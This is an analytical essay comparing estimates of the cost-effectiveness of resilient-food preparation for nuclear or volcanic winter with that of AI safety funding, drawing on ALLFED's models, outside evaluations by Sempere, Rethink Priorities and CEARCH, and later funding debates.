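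These thresholds partly provide the check that Bates asked for. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoint of the industry paper's range for AGI safety is about 2 basis points per billion, very close to the median threshold. The model's estimate for AGI safety therefore seems to be roughly at the level where these people would still fund it, though six answers are not much evidence.

Figures per billion dollars also make resilience look more scalable than it is. With average inputs, nuclear war and harvest shocks together threaten about 13% of humanity's potential in the S model and less than 3% in the E model, so no amount of preparation could save 20% of that potential in either model.

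A reader of the 2019 draft proposed a simpler argument that needs no model of AGI safety. By this reasoning, donors willing to spend $3 billion on AI safety must value the world at no less than that, so a 1% chance of saving it is worth at least $30 million, about the price of preparing for a loss of industry. The reader concluded that such work deserved at least 1% of the AI safety budget, and one of the authors welcomed this as a succinct statement of the case.

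The argument is persuasive if $30 million buys a 1% chance of saving the world. Model 1's averages imply a somewhat higher chance, but Model 2's imply about 0.004%, worth only $120,000 at the same valuation. However, the $3 billion is a minimum valuation, since donors do not expect that sum to save the world with certainty, so the argument can show that a programme is worth funding but cannot rule one out.

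### How the risks affect each other

The same reader doubted that losing industry would necessarily be bad for the long-term future. Building more capable AI takes supercomputers, while safety research depends on them much less, so safety researchers might have time to catch up after a collapse. The reader thought a delay of a thousand years would matter little if humanity's future is vast. The reader also imagined burying a supercomputer for a civilisation that had solved AI safety in the meantime, but did not want to encourage anyone to cause a collapse.

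The author who replied agreed that losing industry could prove beneficial, but noted that it would leave humanity exposed to supervolcanoes and asteroids for longer. Nobody would do safety research if civilisation collapsed, and a world without industry could support few researchers, who would "just be doing math on paper".

The papers' own figures support the author's position. Even if a global loss of industry removed the AGI risk completely, that would save about 5% of humanity's potential, while the loss of industry would reduce it by 7% in Model 2 and 16% in Model 1. But for someone who puts the AGI risk at 20% or more, the benefit of removing it could exceed the loss, and preparing for the disaster might do harm.

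The author suggested accounting for this with the models' moral hazard input, which covers the chance that preparation makes disasters more likely or more severe. That input changes the benefit by only about 3% in either direction in Model 1 and is zero in Model 2. The input would have to exceed 100% to make preparation harmful. The food survey could not have detected a positive effect, because its question was how much a disaster would reduce humanity's potential. Denkenberger and colleagues acknowledge that this wording assumes the effect is negative.

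Bates considered the assumption that the risks are independent awkward but not a major flaw, and noted that the model needed it only because it included AGI. Denkenberger and colleagues mention that AGI could lock in bad values left by a disaster, and that people might shut down the world's electricity to stop a rogue AGI, so that the AGI risk would itself cause the loss of industry. In their reply to The Unjournal, they added that AI in nuclear command systems could change the likelihood of war.

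The timing of AGI may matter more than any of these. Denkenberger and colleagues accept that resilient foods would stop being useful once AGI arrived, since it would either destroy humanity or provide much better ways to survive a disaster. Yet in the E model, preparations last 75 years on average. If AGI arrived after 20 years, almost three-quarters of their benefit would disappear, and resilient foods' average advantage over AGI safety would fall from tenfold to less than threefold.

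## How outside estimates rank resilience against AI safety

ALLFED's estimates of its own value rose with each revision. In a 2017 forum post, Denkenberger asked whether alternate foods, his term then for resilient foods, deserved at least as much money as AI. In his model, the average dollar of a $100 million food programme was worth about three times as much as a dollar spent on AI safety, and the last dollar about half as much. An update in 2018 raised these figures to 15 times and three times, and the food paper's S model raised them to 20 times and six times. Much of the 2018 increase came from counting ways to cause lasting harm besides collapse without recovery.

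Denkenberger knew that such estimates tend to get worse over time, as GiveWell had found with programmes against poverty. He expected his own to improve because he thought his assumptions were cautious. They did improve in his later models, but outsiders who chose their own inputs have reached much lower figures.

Early on, one reader asked why anyone would grow food without sunlight after a 10% harvest shortfall, when farmers could plant more land. Denkenberger replied that the main need would be for animal feed. He said companies already made bacterial protein for fish feed, and crop residues could yield sugar for people and leftovers for livestock. His reply suggests that these foods are feasible, but it doesn't show that they would cost less than planting more land.

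A reader of the 2018 update found the upper end of Denkenberger's range for the yearly chance of nuclear war, 7%, implausible. It would mean a war every 14 years, after more than 70 years without one. Denkenberger agreed that the top of the range should be cut off because of that record. But, assuming logarithmic returns, he thought that even someone a hundred times less optimistic about the foods would have about 60% confidence in spending the next dollar on them.

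### What outsiders get from their own inputs

Sempere (2021), in *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations*, reran the 2018 model with his own numbers. ALLFED's version had given about 95% confidence that the next dollar would do more good if spent on food than on AI, while Sempere got about 50%. For the whole $100 million, he got 15%, which he thought was too low. He disagreed strongly with ALLFED about the risk of cost overruns and how much its work would help in a disaster.

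The contrast made Sempere distrust the 95% figure. He also saw his result as a kind of sensitivity test, in which the case for working on the problem held up better than he might have expected. He called that case "relatively solid". But even at 50% confidence, AI safety could do far more good on average than resilience, as it does in the industry paper's Model 2.

Sempere's remaining doubts were about ALLFED itself. Some of his colleagues thought its work was poor, and nobody had answered his questions about its budget and staff numbers. He wanted independent experts to judge the research, and warned readers against using his evaluations for real decisions. According to Denkenberger, Sempere has since said that he respects ALLFED more.

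Marie Buhl built a separate model in 2022 for Rethink Priorities' *Speedrun*, one of a series of quick studies that the research group used to decide which new organisations to help found. Buhl considered a series of pilot projects, costing $10 million to $100 million, to show that producers could scale up resilient foods quickly in a nuclear winter. The main inputs were:

- a 0.18% existential risk from nuclear war this century
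- a 15% to 60% chance that the pilots would lead governments or philanthropists to have strong food plans
- a 5% to 30% cut in the risk if they did

The last two were intuitions. The model's estimate was about $260 million for each basis point of existential risk averted, with a 70% interval from $2.2 million to $2.7 billion. This met Rethink Priorities' usual standard of $500 million per basis point but not its stricter one of $100 million. Buhl had no background in natural science, spent 15 to 20 hours on the study, and expected it to contain mistakes. She also thought the standards were probably out of date by publication because the funding situation had changed.

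Buhl judged ALLFED's estimates to be about 100 times as optimistic as her own. They disagreed most about how likely a full-scale nuclear war is to ruin humanity's long-term future. Buhl's range was 0.12% to 2%, while the food paper's was 1% to 90%. She suspected that ALLFED's respondents had considered every effect of a war, whereas she had considered mainly hunger. She also left out 10% food shortfalls because she guessed that they posed trivial existential risk, although they account for about half the benefit in the S model. Finally, she was two to five times less optimistic about what resilience projects would achieve.

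Buhl still thought the pilots were probably worth doing, but not by Rethink Priorities. ALLFED was already working on them, and a Penn State University team had about $3 million from Open Philanthropy for related research. In a similarly rough model, a project to develop cheap, high-quality protective equipment against pandemics had looked about ten times as cost-effective. For a donor concerned with existential risk, pandemic equipment may therefore be a stronger alternative to resilient foods than AI safety is.

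### Resilience and AI safety in the same unit

Buhl's figure is easier to compare with the food paper's when both are expressed as the cost per microprobability (0.0001% of existential risk, or a hundredth of a basis point). The AGI safety figure below is the median for the three-billionth dollar, as Denkenberger reported it in 2026.

| Estimate | Cost per microprobability |
|---|---|
| Resilient foods, E model | $5,000 |
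| Resilient foods, S model | $17,000 |
| AGI safety, ALLFED's median | $2.5 million |
| Resilient food pilots, Rethink Priorities | $2.6 million |

The E model gives a figure of 500 for how many times as cost-effective resilient foods are as AGI safety, while Buhl's figure makes the two equally cost-effective. The food paper finds resilient foods only 10 to 20 times as cost-effective for the average dollar because it compares means rather than medians.

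The two causes also come out level when the calculation uses average inputs. Multiplying the midpoints of Buhl's ranges gives:

0.18% × 37.5% × 17.5% ≈ 0.012%, or 118 microprobabilities

$55 million ÷ 118 ≈ $470,000 per microprobability

The food paper's average inputs for AGI safety give about $500,000. The evidence is too uncertain to support such a close match. Buhl's interval runs from $22,000 to $27 million per microprobability, or from nearly as good as the S model to ten times worse than AGI safety.

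The estimates also measure somewhat different things. Buhl counted existential risk from nuclear winter, while ALLFED counted any loss of humanity's potential, including the effects of worse values. Buhl's figure is for a whole series of pilots, whereas the AGI safety figure is for the next dollar in a field that has already spent $3 billion. The AGI safety figure is still ALLFED's own calculation, so only the resilience figure comes from an outsider.

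### Lives saved in the near term

The Centre for Exploratory Altruism Research (CEARCH), which looks for promising causes, counted deaths and years of healthy life instead of existential risk. In *Resilience to Nuclear & Volcanic Winter* (2024), it estimated that a campaign of about $1 million to persuade a few key governments to prepare would avert 6,000 deaths on average, or about $170 per death. CEARCH considers this about 30 times as cost-effective as a typical GiveWell-recommended charity.

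This supports ALLFED's cause more than it supports the food programme. CEARCH puts the chance of sudden global cooling of at least 1°C over land at about 1 in 400 a year, mostly from volcanoes. It expects most of the harm to come from cooling of 1°C to 4°C, when governments could help a great deal by giving animal feed to people, reducing waste and keeping trade open. CEARCH therefore recommends spending the next dollar on advocacy rather than food research. This gives some support to the reader who had questioned the need for sunless foods in a mild shortfall.

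ALLFED replied that nuclear war was more likely than CEARCH assumed and would probably involve more weapons. It also argued that advocacy depends on research, and that new foods could help even in smaller crises, because a 1% fall in food output raises prices by about 7%. CEARCH's researcher accepted that advocacy builds on research but kept the recommendation. The result for nuclear winter depends heavily on how much soot burning cities produce. A more pessimistic assumption about soot raised the 75th percentile for cooling from 0.66°C to 3°C.

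The comparison with GiveWell's charities also depends heavily on the method used. CEARCH's earlier *Intermediate Report on Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* estimated that a pilot study of one resilient food would be about 14 times as cost-effective as those charities. A commenter who combined the same three probability estimates using a different kind of average got 2.5 times.

### The Impact List exchange

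Denkenberger used both Buhl's and CEARCH's figures in a discussion under Elliot Olds's *Introducing Impact List* (2026). Olds's website ranks philanthropists by the good their donations do, relying heavily on language models for the estimates. Denkenberger asked for ALLFED to be grouped with AI safety rather than disaster relief. He wrote that ALLFED's papers favoured resilience over AI safety, "but external analyses were closer to on par".

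He pointed out that the website's cost for AI safety, $137 per life saved over the next 100 years, was close to CEARCH's $170. But the website counts a life as 80 healthy years, while GiveWell, according to Denkenberger, counts about 30 to 37 for each death averted. Per healthy year, AI safety costs about $1.70 on the website's figures and CEARCH's campaign costs about $4.20, which makes AI safety about 2.5 times as cost-effective.

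In July 2026 Olds had two language models, GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable, assess ALLFED with little guidance. Denkenberger responded that the models had missed Buhl's and Sempere's work, and Olds then added a long-term estimate based on Buhl's. The estimate assumed that a donation to a resilient food organisation reduces risk by a third as much per dollar as Buhl's pilots, and that strong work across the wider field of resilience achieves half as much per dollar as the organisation. The resulting cost per microprobability was about $7.8 million for the organisation and $15.6 million for the wider field. The website's figure for AI safety was $1.2 million, making it about 6 times as cost-effective as the organisation and 13 times as cost-effective as the wider field.

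Denkenberger objected to both reductions. He argued that ALLFED had received so little money that its next dollar should do more good than the average dollar of Buhl's large project. ALLFED was also now planning much cheaper pilots, such as growing plants in simulated nuclear winter conditions. He also noticed an inconsistency in the models. The near-term estimate marked down food pilots because only advocacy had a published evaluation, while the long-term estimate marked down everything except food pilots because only the pilots had one.

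The inconsistency is real, but a reduction can be reasonable when evaluators have measured the most promising project, as CEARCH did with advocacy. The argument about the next dollar is strong if the cheapest useful work remains undone. Either way, the exchange adds little independent evidence because the long-term estimate is Buhl's with two unmeasured adjustments. Olds acknowledged having no reputation as a researcher and worried that feedback would sway language models too easily.

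### More spending and less time

In the same discussion, Denkenberger argued that the case for resilience relative to AI safety had not changed much since 2021. He expected total spending on AI safety to far exceed the $3 billion in the papers, which would make the next dollar spent on it less valuable. He also thought the war in Ukraine and advances in AI had raised the yearly risk of nuclear war and engineered pandemics. But AGI now seemed likely to arrive sooner, leaving fewer years in which resilience could matter.

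The papers' assumptions make it possible to check whether these changes cancel out. Under logarithmic returns, resilience's lead over AI safety changes by roughly this factor:

(AI safety spending ÷ $3 billion) × (yearly risk now ÷ yearly risk then) × (useful years left ÷ years assumed)

If AGI arrived in ten years and made the preparations obsolete, they would last half as long as the 20 years the S model assumed. Doubling either AI safety spending or the yearly risk would then restore resilience's original lead over AI safety in that model. The E model assumed the preparations would last 75 years, so restoring the lead there would take $22 billion of AI safety spending, or $11 billion if the yearly risk had also doubled.

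Buhl's estimate is just as sensitive to its assumptions, because it counts the risk of nuclear war until the end of the century. If it counted only the first ten years, with the risk spread evenly over time, the pilots would cost about $20 million per microprobability instead of $2.6 million and would meet neither of Rethink Priorities' standards.

Spending on AI safety has grown. In 2025 ALLFED said its yearly needs were less than 1% of what the effective altruism community was giving to AI safety. If those needs were at least the $800,000 it was trying to raise, the community was giving more than $80 million a year, compared with the $10 million a year in the food paper. At $80 million a year, donations would still take almost 40 years to reach $3 billion.

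Denkenberger's expectation therefore depends on spending by AI companies, whose safety staff he counts, and on new donors. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill says technical safety researchers could start on about $1 million a year, including shares, at some employers. Paying a thousand people that much would cost $1 billion a year. MacAskill also expects billions of dollars in new donations from people whose wealth has grown with AI, though not all for AI safety.

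These figures make Denkenberger's claim plausible for the S model but harder to defend for the E model. A higher yearly risk is also disputable, since CEARCH puts the chance of a nuclear conflict with at least 100 detonations in the United States, Russia or China at about 0.1% a year, well below the food paper's average of 0.7% for full-scale war. Denkenberger's list of changes also omits the danger from AI itself. If AGI is twice as dangerous as the papers assumed, AI safety work is twice as valuable, provided it is as effective as before.

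### Funders and the case for a mixed portfolio

ALLFED's main donor is the investor Jaan Tallinn, who gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to Denkenberger's comments on *Introducing Impact List*. The Effective Altruism Forum's page on *ALLFED* records nearly $1.3 million from the fund by June 2022. ALLFED ran short of money in 2025, as funders were shifting towards AI safety, and Denkenberger warned in *ALLFED emergency appeal* that it would have to halve its budget without new support.

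SFF allocated $34.3 million in 2025, of which about $29 million went to AI and $2.5 million to biosecurity, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025). Other catastrophic risks shared the remainder with causes such as fertility and mathematics. In its review of 2025, ALLFED thanked SFF for its continued support and announced a project to engage American policymakers, which is the kind of work CEARCH recommended. Longview, which advises large donors, is paying for the project.

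The shortage of money is weak evidence about the papers, since funders can turn towards AI without having judged ALLFED's calculations. However, ALLFED's own claim has become more modest. The food paper estimated that the next dollar for resilience was worth 100 to 400 times as much as one for AI safety, while in the 2025 appeal Denkenberger wrote that it was "still competitive" with AI safety.

MacAskill wants effective altruism to make the transition to a world with AGI a major focus. His suggested list of causes adds AI welfare, AI-enabled coups and the governance of space, among others, to established ones such as global health and biological risks. Food resilience is not on the list, though he calls it illustrative. He argues against devoting all of the movement's resources to AGI, because he sees a reasonable chance that AI will not surpass humans within ten years and wants the movement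 to be robust to that outcome. He also favours neglected causes, where extra people and money can do more.

Both arguments apply to ALLFED. Its preparations are worth most if AGI comes late, because a portfolio devoted to the AGI transition would then have left the world exposed to decades of other risks. They might also save many lives in a volcanic winter that didn't threaten civilisation. A donor who is nearly certain that AGI will arrive within a few years has less reason to fund them, though a nuclear war could still happen first.

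Diminishing returns also favour funding both causes, but they limit how much should go to food resilience. Suppose Buhl is right that the average dollar of a $30 million food programme matches a dollar spent on AI safety, and that returns are logarithmic from the $1 million the food paper counts as already spent. The first dollar after that $1 million would be worth eight or nine times as much as one spent on AI safety, but the advantage would disappear once total spending reached $8 million or $9 million. ALLFED has already spent part of that amount. An $800,000 appeal could still fit within the limit, but a $100 million programme would be justified only if nuclear war or food shortages threatened far more of the future than Buhl estimated.
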